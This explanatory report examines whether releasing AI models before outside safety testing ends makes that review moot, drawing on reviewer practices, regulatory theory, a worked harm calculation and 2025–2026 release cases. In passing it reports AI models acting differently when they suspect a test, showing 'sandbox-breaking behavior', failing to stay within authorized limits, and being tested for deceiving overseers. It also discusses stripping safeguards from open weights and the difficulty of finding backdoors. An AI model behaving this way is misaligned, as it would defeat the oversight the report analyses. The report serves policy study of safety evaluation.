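# Deployment before review: can releasing an AI model early make outside safety review moot?

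## What is outside safety review of an AI model, and what would make it moot?

Outside safety review of an AI model is testing or assessment by a body other than its developer, such as a government institute or an independent evaluator. Reviewers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a chemical weapon. They also try to get past the developer's safeguards on those abilities. Much of the work happens in the days or weeks before release, since one of its main uses is to inform the decision to release. Findings that arrive after release can't inform that decision, though they may still have other uses.

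How much early release weakens an outside review depends largely on what the developer can still take back and what the reviewer had the power to do before the release.

### From finished training to open weights

Deployment means making a model available for use, usually in stages. At the end of training, the developer holds the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and its own staff are normally the first to use it. During this internal use, the developer can still undo almost anything about the model itself by retraining it, adding safeguards, or shelving it without the public ever hearing of it. But it cannot undo what the model has already done or get back what an intruder has copied. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, makes a similar point in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). After someone gained unauthorized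 access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, ARI concluded that major security incidents can happen whether or not a developer releases a model, and that checks before release are "necessary but insufficient".

Access for selected partners comes next. These are typically companies that use the model under contract while it runs on the developer's servers. The developer can cut off any of them, but they keep what they have already learned from the model.

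Public hosted access opens the model to anyone who signs up. The model still runs on servers its developer controls, so the developer can restrict or withdraw it. Such a withdrawal is called a recall, and it can be very fast. On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). A set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted all the restrictions on June 30. A recall stops only future use, so users kept the code and text they already had and whatever they had learned about getting around the safeguards.

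Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy, run it on their own machines and train the safeguards out of it. The developer can take down its own download page, but it cannot recall the copies. Some developers never publish the weights of their strongest models, while others publish them on the day of release.

### The reviewers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body set up in November 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It lists its main concerns as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and risks from autonomous systems. In reply to a parliamentary question about mandatory testing before deployment, the junior minister Narayan (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested over 30.

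A reviewer that relies on voluntary access can lose it before the timing of a release becomes an issue. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. The following month, the Telegraph reported that Washington had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, but had now dropped the request (*US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, The Business Times).

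Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It too began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 all five major US developers had agreed to give it models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The administration has since renamed it again, and NIST's page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says its evaluations focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) puts its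 budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Independent evaluators do similar work from outside government. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete on its own. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether a model deceives the people who oversee it. Both depend on what developers choose to show them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. It also describes Apollo's concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, which rarely deceived anyone in the tests but may have recognized that it was being tested.

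### Why testing takes time

A reviewer needs tasks that the model has not seen before, because models pick up widely published tests in training, which inflates their scores. Writing such tasks is slow. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. It was the first test from a partnership with CAISI that began in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions may not have taken all twenty months to produce, and reviewers can do much of this work before a model arrives. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in 2025, describes designing experiments, and even drafting the reports, before the testers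 get access.

Testers cannot draw out a model's full ability in advance. They vary the instructions, give the model software tools, and sometimes train it further on the subject of the test. If they stop early, the low score reflects their effort more than the model's limits. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the usual cap on an AI agent's computing power in a test changed the ability measured. Reviewers also ask for versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got past it.

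Testers also attack the model's safeguards, much as a hostile user would. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute reports finding vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It also compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other's. As safeguards improve, a fixed testing window becomes less adequate, because reviewers need longer to either find a vulnerability or have much reason to think there is none.

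AISI's early account sorted tests into tiers, with worrying results in one tier triggering the next:

| Tier | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days; one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out ability, some expert attack | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert attack, sometimes trials with human users | Several weeks |

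The institute called these tiers a work in progress and has since developed its tools further, but the tiers still help in judging how much time developers give evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough time to run the automated tests but hardly enough to check them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any leading developer had given outside evaluators more than that. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only the obvious faults, because they lack the time to design new methods or repeat failed tests.

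A longer review ties up the developer's staff and may delay the release. The model can also change considerably during 20 business days, so the version being tested may no longer be the one the public gets. AISI has considered testing an earlier, similar model instead, but how similar it must be is an open scientific question.

### What a reviewer can do with a finding

A reviewer may have the power to inform, advise, block or recall. Informing means giving the results to the developer, the government or the public. Advising adds a recommendation, such as fixing a safeguard or delaying the release. Blocking means forbidding the release, and recalling means ordering the model's withdrawal after release.

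Most AI reviewers can only inform and advise. Britain's AISI gives its findings to companies and works with them to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In the United States, NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and The Next Web describes CAISI as an office with no statutory authority. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The June order against Anthropic came from the department that houses CAISI, but it relied on export controls, not any power of the testing center.

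There is a reasonable argument for keeping things this way, at least for now. The AI Security Institute itself judged the science too young for testers to certify a model as safe, so making release depend on a pass could give the public false comfort. The argument is weaker against a power to block release when testers find a dangerous capability. A tester who has watched a model carry out a dangerous task knows that it can, while a tester who saw no such thing may have run out of time.

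### What "moot" means

In law a case is moot when a ruling could no longer make a difference to the parties, and courts generally decline to decide it, with exceptions. Suppose a student sues for a university place, attends while the case is pending, and is about to graduate when it reaches the judges. Nothing they order would change her position. (The everyday sense of "moot", open to debate, is a different one.)

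In the looser policy sense, a review is moot when its outcome can no longer change what it was meant to decide. No judge has to declare it moot, and the testers may still produce excellent findings. Whether a review is moot therefore depends on its purpose. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on June 16, 2026. The assessment kept its full value after the release if its purpose was to tell American officials and users what the model can do, but it would have been wholly moot if it had been meant to decide whether Z.ai should publish the weights.

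In many cases, early release makes a review only partly moot. Suppose that a week after a hosted model's public release, testers find a reliable way to make it help with a cyberattack. Advice to postpone the launch is now useless, but advice to repair the safeguard is still useful because the developer can change a hosted model overnight. However, anyone who found the same trick during that week could already have used it. How much value the review has lost depends on what happened in that time.

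Pre-emption by release means releasing a model before a review ends, so that the review loses its influence on the release, whether or not the developer intended this. It can happen only if the review could have influenced the release in the first place. If the developer would have kept to its launch date whatever the testers found, waiting for them would not have changed the release. Outsiders have difficulty telling the two situations apart because the dates look the same in both.

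### Rules about timing

Laws that make people wait for a review use a few common terms, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. In one country, a rule called a deployment hold forbids release until a review ends or a set period has passed. A developer there wants to open a hosted model to the public on April 15.

The *notice period* is how far ahead the developer must announce its plan. Here it is 45 days, so the developer must tell the reviewer by March 1, and the reviewer can then start preparing its tests. The *waiting period* is a fixed span during which the developer may not release the model, regardless of what the reviewer is doing. Here it lasts 30 days and starts when the reviewer has the model and a complete file. The developer delivers both on March 15, so the earliest lawful release date is April 14, and the plan still holds. If it had delivered them ten days later, it would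 have had to wait until April 24, even though it gave notice on time.

On April 14 the reviewer, uneasy about its early results, opens a full review. This puts the developer under a *standstill*, a legal duty not to carry out the planned act during a review (or, in some fields, during a period for challenge), so it cannot launch on April 15. The reviewer has 40 days, which makes the review deadline May 24. On May 1 it asks for some missing test records. This *stops the clock*, meaning that days spent waiting for the developer's answer do not count towards the 40. The answer takes 12 days, so the deadline moves to June 5.

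June 5 passes without a decision. The *default rule*, which sets the legal effect of a missed deadline, determines what happens next. If silence counts as permission, the developer may release the model on June 6 with the review unfinished. If silence counts as refusal, the model stays off the market until the reviewer decides.

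## By what routes can an early release defeat a review?

A finding that arrives after release may change nothing, for at least five reasons. The developer may have no way to take the model back. The harm may have already happened. People may depend on the product so much that no one is willing to withdraw it. The finding may apply to a version that nobody uses any more. The reviewer may have nothing left to bargain with. Several of these reasons can apply to the same release.

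### The release cannot be undone

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer also can no longer update their safety filters or watch for misuse. If a tester finds a dangerous ability a week after the weights are published, the developer may agree with the report but cannot change the copies people already have.

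Users can also train out the safeguards built into the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, and the concern is about determined users. These users may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to study directly because the developer monitors their use. Publishing one model's weights could therefore make a hosted model easier to attack, even if the hosted model had passed its own review.

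Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a sturdier safeguard, but the developer has to do it much earlier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the data before training, so the model had less dangerous knowledge for anyone to restore. They quote earlier research which found that later training usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can revive the abilities underneath. If a reviewer discovers a few weeks before publication that a model knows too much about a dangerous subject, filtering can't fix this quickly, because the developer would have to train the model again. With open weights, even a review that finishes before release may leave the developer with little choice except to publish or not.

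### Harm before the finding

A recall stops only future use, so it does nothing for a company that a criminal has already broken into with the model's help. Early release may let such harm start sooner, and if the developer offers evaluators no special access, it can also delay a recall by making the model harder to review. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with no access before release have only the commercial version to test. Its guardrails can hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may leave evaluators with too few runs for a statistically sound result.

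How much harm occurs between a model's release and its recall depends on the kind of harm. If fraud builds up steadily, a month of it is a small part of a year's total. But a single catastrophic misuse could happen on any day, and if it happened on the second day, a recall on the thirtieth would do little good.

### Users and investors come to depend on the product

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling any new technology. While the technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow", as *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for what it takes to correct a mistaken decision, and he advised choosing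 options that are easy to correct.

Testing before release is one way to ease the dilemma, because it provides some knowledge while control is still easy. A developer that releases before the tests end loses much of that advantage, because the knowledge arrives at about the same time but is harder to act on.

Part of the extra difficulty is political. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses the term in its title for building a business whose success depends heavily on getting the law changed. Companies that do this start in a legal grey area, try to grow "too big to ban", and then ask their users for political support. The strategy depends on speed. A company can find customers faster than officials can debate, pass and enforce a rule.

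The article's 2016 draft, Barry and Pollman (2016), follows the ride-hailing company Uber through several such fights. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop operating, Uber hired lobbyists and sent its Virginia users the contact details of the official involved. Hundreds of them emailed him within days. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, and Uber received a temporary permit some weeks later. In New York, Uber's users sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days opposing the mayor's proposal to cap the service, and the city dropped it. Uber spent money to help build this support, at times cutting fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. One commentator quoted in the draft saw each new customer as a constituent who would complain if anyone took Uber away.

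Uber lost some of its fights, and its tactic works only for a product that the public likes. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because an AI developer that releases early usually breaks no law and may have no political aim. But dependence can build up without anyone planning it, as businesses write software around a model, their staff rearrange their work, and investors pay for revenue that they expect to continue. Customers may object to losing an AI model even though they can often switch to the previous version or to a competitor's, just as New Yorkers wrote to the mayor about Uber even though they had taxis.

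A company can also make withdrawal more expensive on purpose. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) analyzes a regulator that first decides whether to allow an activity, then learns its effects, and then decides whether to order the company to undo it. The regulator gives the order only if the harm still to come is greater than the cost of undoing the activity. Some harmful activities therefore continue even though the regulator would have blocked them had it known their effects. If the company can influence the cost of undoing the activity, it will choose a higher cost than is best for society, because that makes a reversal less likely. The paper's example is Facebook, which bought WhatsApp with regulators' approval and later began to integrate the two platforms, making a breakup costlier. An AI developer might similarly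 make withdrawal costlier by building a new model into widely used office software, whether or not it had the regulator in mind.

### A newer version replaces the one under review

If a review starts at release and takes six weeks, and the developer replaces the model after eight, the findings apply to the current product for only two weeks. After that, the developer can say, perhaps truthfully, that the new version fixes the problem, and the reviewer has to test that version to find out.

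Some findings stay valid through more model updates than others. A finding about safeguards can soon be out of date, since a small update can close a gap or open one. A finding about the model's capabilities should still hold if the new version is the same underlying model with some further training, given the research on "wrappers" that O'Brien and colleagues quote. It is harder to apply findings to a successor trained from scratch. The successor will often be more capable, so a danger in the old model is a reason to expect at least as much danger in the new one, but a clean result for the old model is weak evidence that the new one is safe.

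Replacement also makes errors harder to correct. Charnock and colleagues note that independent replication requires lasting access to the same model after newer ones replace it. Without that access, a second team can't check the first team's result, and a developer can dispute the result and leave the dispute unresolved. A hold on the first release would not help if the developer could update the model the day after release.

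### The reviewer loses bargaining power

Before a launch, the reviewer has some leverage over the developer. Under a deployment hold, the developer wants permission to release, which the reviewer can affect. Even under a voluntary arrangement, it may want a favorable report to publish on launch day, and a tester still waiting for an answer can say the report isn't ready. After the launch, the developer has less reason to answer quickly.

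In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) study a regulator that can investigate a product only once it is on the market. If the regulator has proof of harm, it can ban the product or impose a fine. Without proof, it cannot impose a fine, and an attempted ban succeeds only with some probability, which represents political and judicial hurdles. Under a hold, the developer bears the burden of missing evidence, at least until the review deadline, because the product stays off the market. Releasing the product first shifts that burden to the regulator.

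Early release also changes the company's incentive to investigate harms. In this analysis, when the expected harm is modest, the regulator leaves the product on sale as long as the harm is unknown. A company that uncovered a harm would only be fined, so it has no incentive to investigate. Similarly, a developer may have little reason to give an outside tester records after the launch, since they could hurt the developer and can't bring the launch forward.

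This argument has two limits. First, Figueroa and colleagues are writing about products that are hard to modify once someone identifies the harm, such as asbestos, whereas the developer of a hosted model can often repair it. A repair is a much smaller request than a ban, so a reviewer who asks for one may well get it. Second, a credible threat of recall preserves some bargaining power. Ottaviani and Wickelgren describe a "discipline effect", in which a company behaves better after approval so that the regulator won't reverse the decision. They suggest that this could explain why Facebook limited the forwarding of messages on WhatsApp. But most AI reviewers can't make a credible threat of recall because they have no power to carry it out.

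### What a late review can still do

A safety finding that comes after release can still prompt a recall if the model is hosted, someone has the power or the will to withdraw it, and withdrawal has not become too costly. More often, the finding will lead to better safeguards, which cost the developer far less.

Warning defenders also helps when a model's weights are open. If testers find that a model is good at exploiting a certain software flaw, the software's owners can fix it without anyone's permission. Results can also alert governments to emerging risks, as Charnock and colleagues mention. Late findings can shape the next release too. This may be their most valuable use for an open-weight developer, because the developer can filter the next model's training data.

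There is a good case that late control is often good enough. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds the Collingridge dilemma real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up. The article attributes many such successes to the harm having a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, and finds risks harder to manage when they come from broad, weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI models seem closer to that description, although some of the dangers testers look for, such as chemical weapons, are familiar. The article also counts catching up later as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

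### What a hold is worth: an illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that condition. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. It compares two policies for the same AI model. In one, the developer releases the model at once while outsiders review it. In the other, a hold keeps the model back until the review ends. The quantities are:

- *p*, the chance that the model has a serious flaw
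- *q*, the chance that the review finds the flaw if it is there
- *h*, the harm that the flaw does per day
- *H*, the number of days over which the harm would run if nobody acted
- *T*, the length of the review in days
- *r*, the share of the remaining harm that a recall stops
- *c*, the cost of each day of delay

Take immediate release first, and suppose the flaw is there and the review finds it. Harm runs for the *T* days of the review. A recall then stops a share *r* of the harm in the remaining *H* − *T* days, and the rest goes on. The total comes to *H* − *r*(*H* − *T*) days' worth of harm. A hold prevents all of it, because the developer repairs the model or never releases it. This happens with probability *pq*, but the developer and its customers pay for the delay in every case. The net value of the hold is therefore

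*pqh*[*H* − *r*(*H* − *T*)] − *cT*.

This example assumes that the harm lasts a year (*H* = 365) and the review takes 30 days (*T* = 30). The last column of the table adds two more invented values, a 5% chance of a serious flaw and a 50% chance that the review finds it. That column shows how large the daily harm must be, relative to the daily loss from delay, for the hold to be worthwhile.

| Share of remaining harm that recall stops (*r*) | Days of harm that the hold prevents | Daily harm needed to break even |
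|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect recall) | 30 | 40 times *c* |
| 0.9 | 63.5 | about 19 times *c* |
| 0.5 | 197.5 | about 6 times *c* |
| 0 (no recall) | 365 | about 3.3 times *c* |

A hold prevents more than twice as much harm if a recall would stop only 90% of the remaining harm instead of all of it. The other 10% continues for 335 days, which adds the equivalent of 33.5 days of full harm, more than would occur during the whole review period.

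The length of the review has different effects at the two ends of the table. With perfect recall, the hold prevents the harm that would have occurred during the review, so a longer review prevents more harm but also adds delay. With no recall, the hold prevents 365 days of harm whether the review takes 30 days or 60, so the extra month is justified only if it improves the reviewer's chance of finding the flaw.

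Reversibility is the main variable here because it depends on the form of the release, which the developer chooses and which is known in advance. The chance of a flaw and the harm it would do could each vary by a factor of a hundred, far more than the factor of twelve between the top and bottom of the table, but nobody knows either well before the review, which is supposed to find them out. The five routes also act largely through *r*. Publishing the weights puts it close to zero, dependence lowers it by making a recall slow or partial, and a reviewer without bargaining power may have a finding that leads to no recall.

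The harm in the formula should include only what this release adds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on OpenAI's pre-release tests of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Leading open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably, so on this measure holding back gpt-oss-120b would probably have prevented little harm. In November 2025 the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that still holds, a dangerous ability in a hosted model may be available for download within a year anyway, which suggests a limit on *H* for hosted models.

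The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. One is deterrence, since a developer that expects a review with the power to delay its launch may test more carefully beforehand, which would make a hold worth more. Another is that a hold also keeps the model from defenders, who could have used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. One could count this loss in *c*, but *c* would then be highest for the models that are best at hacking, whose misuse would also do the most harm.

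The example also leaves out the flaws that the review misses. With these invented values, the review misses half of the serious flaws, and delaying the release does little more than postpone their harm. A clean report might even make users less careful.

Some flaws also show up only in use, and the formula doesn't count revealing them as a benefit of early release. Such learning is central to Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, in which the regulator learns nothing about an activity until it happens. They conclude that the regulator should block an activity in advance only if its expected effect on welfare is negative and undoing it would be costly enough. The formula can favor a hold even for an AI model that would probably do more good than harm, because outside testers learn something before release and the hold then ends. The less the testers can learn before release, the weaker that argument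 becomes. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, allow for learning both before and after a product's introduction and conclude that a regulator that requires authorization should grant it leniently.

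## Have AI models been released before outside testers had finished?

Developers have released models that outside testers had for only a week, and in September 2026 Anthropic released one that Britain's AISI had not tested at all. It is harder to tell whether testers had finished, because nobody has to define a complete review in advance when the review is voluntary. Testers do what they can before the launch date and report on that. The public record mostly shows who had access and sometimes for how long, so readers have to estimate what the testers left undone.

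### How long the testers had

In 2025, Anthropic gave outside evaluators one week to test Claude Sonnet 4, according to Charnock and colleagues. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they report one week in one passage and less than a week in another.

In IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), a British government spokesperson says that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists three outside testers for the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Neither article gives how long the testing lasted.

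| Release | Outside testers before release | Time they had |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | One week or less |
| First Mythos model, April 2026 | AISI | Not stated |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | US organizations, but not AISI | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | Not stated |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | AISI, METR and Frontier Design | Not stated |

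### What a week leaves out

In a week, testers can run public benchmarks and try standard ways of getting around a model's safeguards, but Charnock and colleagues argue that this leaves testers little time to build new tests or repeat old ones.

Testers are more likely to see a rare behavior if they can make more attempts. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, and a team can make 500 attempts a week. The chance that the team sees the behavior at least once in the first week is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. After four weeks and 2,000 attempts, it is about 86%. A team with only one week would therefore probably report, accurately, that it had not seen the behavior.

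Extra attempts help less if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

Deeper access can make up for some of the missing time. Most outside testers have what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access: they can send the model requests and read its answers but can't look inside it. With gray-box access, they also get some internal information, such as the probability that the model gives to each possible next piece of text. A tester who can read a small probability directly needs fewer attempts than one who has to wait for a rare answer to appear. Extra documents are less useful in a short review, because the testers have no time to study them. Some faults are also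 very hard to find from outside. Black-box testers could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior, even if they had all the training data.

Giving outside testers more time has a drawback if the developer keeps changing the model during the review. The testers will not have tested the released version, so their results, good or bad, are weaker evidence of how safe it is.

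Testing for a few days just before release mostly avoids this problem, but the tests are shallow. A developer could give testers an early version for several weeks, then the final one for a short retest. This would not require a new kind of access, because Charnock and colleagues list versions from different points in training among the things evaluators could receive.

They base their case for longer reviews on published work and discussions with experts, and do not measure how many more faults a team finds in four weeks than in one. They also assume that the team stays the same size, so a larger team might recover some of the lost time. The testers of Sonnet 4.5 therefore probably left useful work undone, but the short window alone is not evidence that they missed a danger.

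### American testers first

The five major US developers have shown, through their agreements with CAISI, that they are willing to let a government test their models early. The newest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

CAISI's count of its evaluations does not show how many it completed before the models were released, or whether a developer ever delayed a release until an evaluation was finished.

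Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on September 1, 2026, without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). IT Pro, drawing on the Financial Times, describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI had tested the first Mythos model in April, and in June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had received both Mythos and Fable before their release. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. Anthropic did not reply to IT Pro's request for comment.

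A possible explanation came on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

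CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's story to that official and one other person. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic also declined, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story. It adds that Anthropic's launch announcement said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations and promised to work with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

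This makes the request the most likely reason for AISI's exclusion, but Anthropic has not confirmed it. The official's claim that the policy covered every new frontier model is hard to judge, because AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, at about the same time as the Mythos 5.1 launch. The American testers may have already finished with Astra, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested.

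AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, played down the loss. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, he acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1, but wrote that it could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable defense for capabilities, because if several companies reach a similar level at about the same time, testing one company's model gives some indication of what the others can do. The defense is weaker for safeguards, which differ between developers. Testing Astra would not have shown AISI how easily someone could get past the protections on Mythos 5.1.

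Testing in sequence can also leave the second tester with less time, even when everyone involved wants both reviews to happen. Suppose a developer has a model ready four weeks before launch, and the American testers need three weeks. If AISI has to wait for them to finish, it gets one week instead of the four it would have if both started together. Under the White House's request, AISI could have kept its full testing time only if the developer had finished the model earlier or launched it later.

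The US government had dropped the request by October, according to the Telegraph, and AISI was again among the testers when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November.

### Developers that delayed a release

Developers sometimes call off a planned launch for safety reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The decision is good evidence that a test result can stop a launch even when commercial pressure is high. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold a model back until outside testers finished, because the tests were its own.

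On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several delays at his company, and some of the coverage treated them as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six-week delay as a delay to a model's release. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) describes it as a delay to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) also distinguishes the pretraining delay from the release delay.

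The release delay was a separate decision. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, were not yet good enough. He also writes that it had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while testing continued. He doesn't say there how long either measure lasted. The release pause could give outside testers more time, but Amodei doesn't mention waiting for a reviewer.

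Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Opus 5.5 in September and the two 5.2 models in November, shortly before its shares began trading. The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because by his account the company had told investors about such a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

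The objection about dates is a good one, but it may have an answer. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, what Johnson calls "employee-like access". Evaluators with that access might be able to confirm when a training run began and whether a release date changed, if Anthropic lets them see the schedule and publish their findings.

An earlier delay was longer. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and that this probably lost it much of a lead of several months. Approved partners had a Mythos model from April, so from then on the delay applied only to wider release. This kind of staged release helps outside testers even if the developer isn't waiting for them, because they can keep working while relatively few people have the model.

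Anthropic's written policy offers less assurance than these examples. In February 2026 the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The delays in November show that it may still choose to slow down, but reviewers can't count on this, because the company could end a delay after two weeks when they need four.

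In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for legislation on testing and on the pace of AI development rather than relying on voluntary restraint alone. He rejects a halt to development as "both infeasible and undesirable," but thinks a single company that ignores safety standards could put the public at risk even if most others follow them. Mathur reports that under Amodei's proposal, regulators could block a release if they judged the risks unacceptable.

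### Haste or avoidance?

A short review is weak evidence that a developer wanted to avoid scrutiny. Stronger evidence would be an internal message about what the testers might find, or a launch moved up after the testers raised a concern. None of the cases described here includes such evidence.

Commercial haste is the simplest explanation for the short reviews of Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, since a longer review can delay a release. Anthropic invited the testers and, in its reports on the models, published the figures on the testers' access that Charnock and colleagues used. It would have had little reason to do either if it had wanted to escape review.

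Haste explains the Mythos 5.1 case less well. A rushed launch would probably have limited every tester's access, but Anthropic gave access to American organizations and none to AISI. It looks like Anthropic excluded AISI deliberately, probably at the US government's request, but there is no good evidence that it was trying to avoid review altogether.

Outside testers had GPT-6 Astra and the 5.2 models before release, but the available accounts don't show how long they had or whether they asked for more time, so it is unclear whether the developer rushed them. Developers could settle much of this by publishing the date each tester received the model, which version it was, and what planned testing was not completed by launch day.

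## What did three releases of summer 2026 show about the timing of review?

Three releases in June and July 2026 have better documented timelines than most. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and had to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 organizations and released it to the public 13 days later. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model for 11 days before publishing the weights, and government testers reported on it during that time.

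### Fable 5: withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, and when one blocked a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic explained in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that it had set these safeguards to err on the side of blocking so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly".

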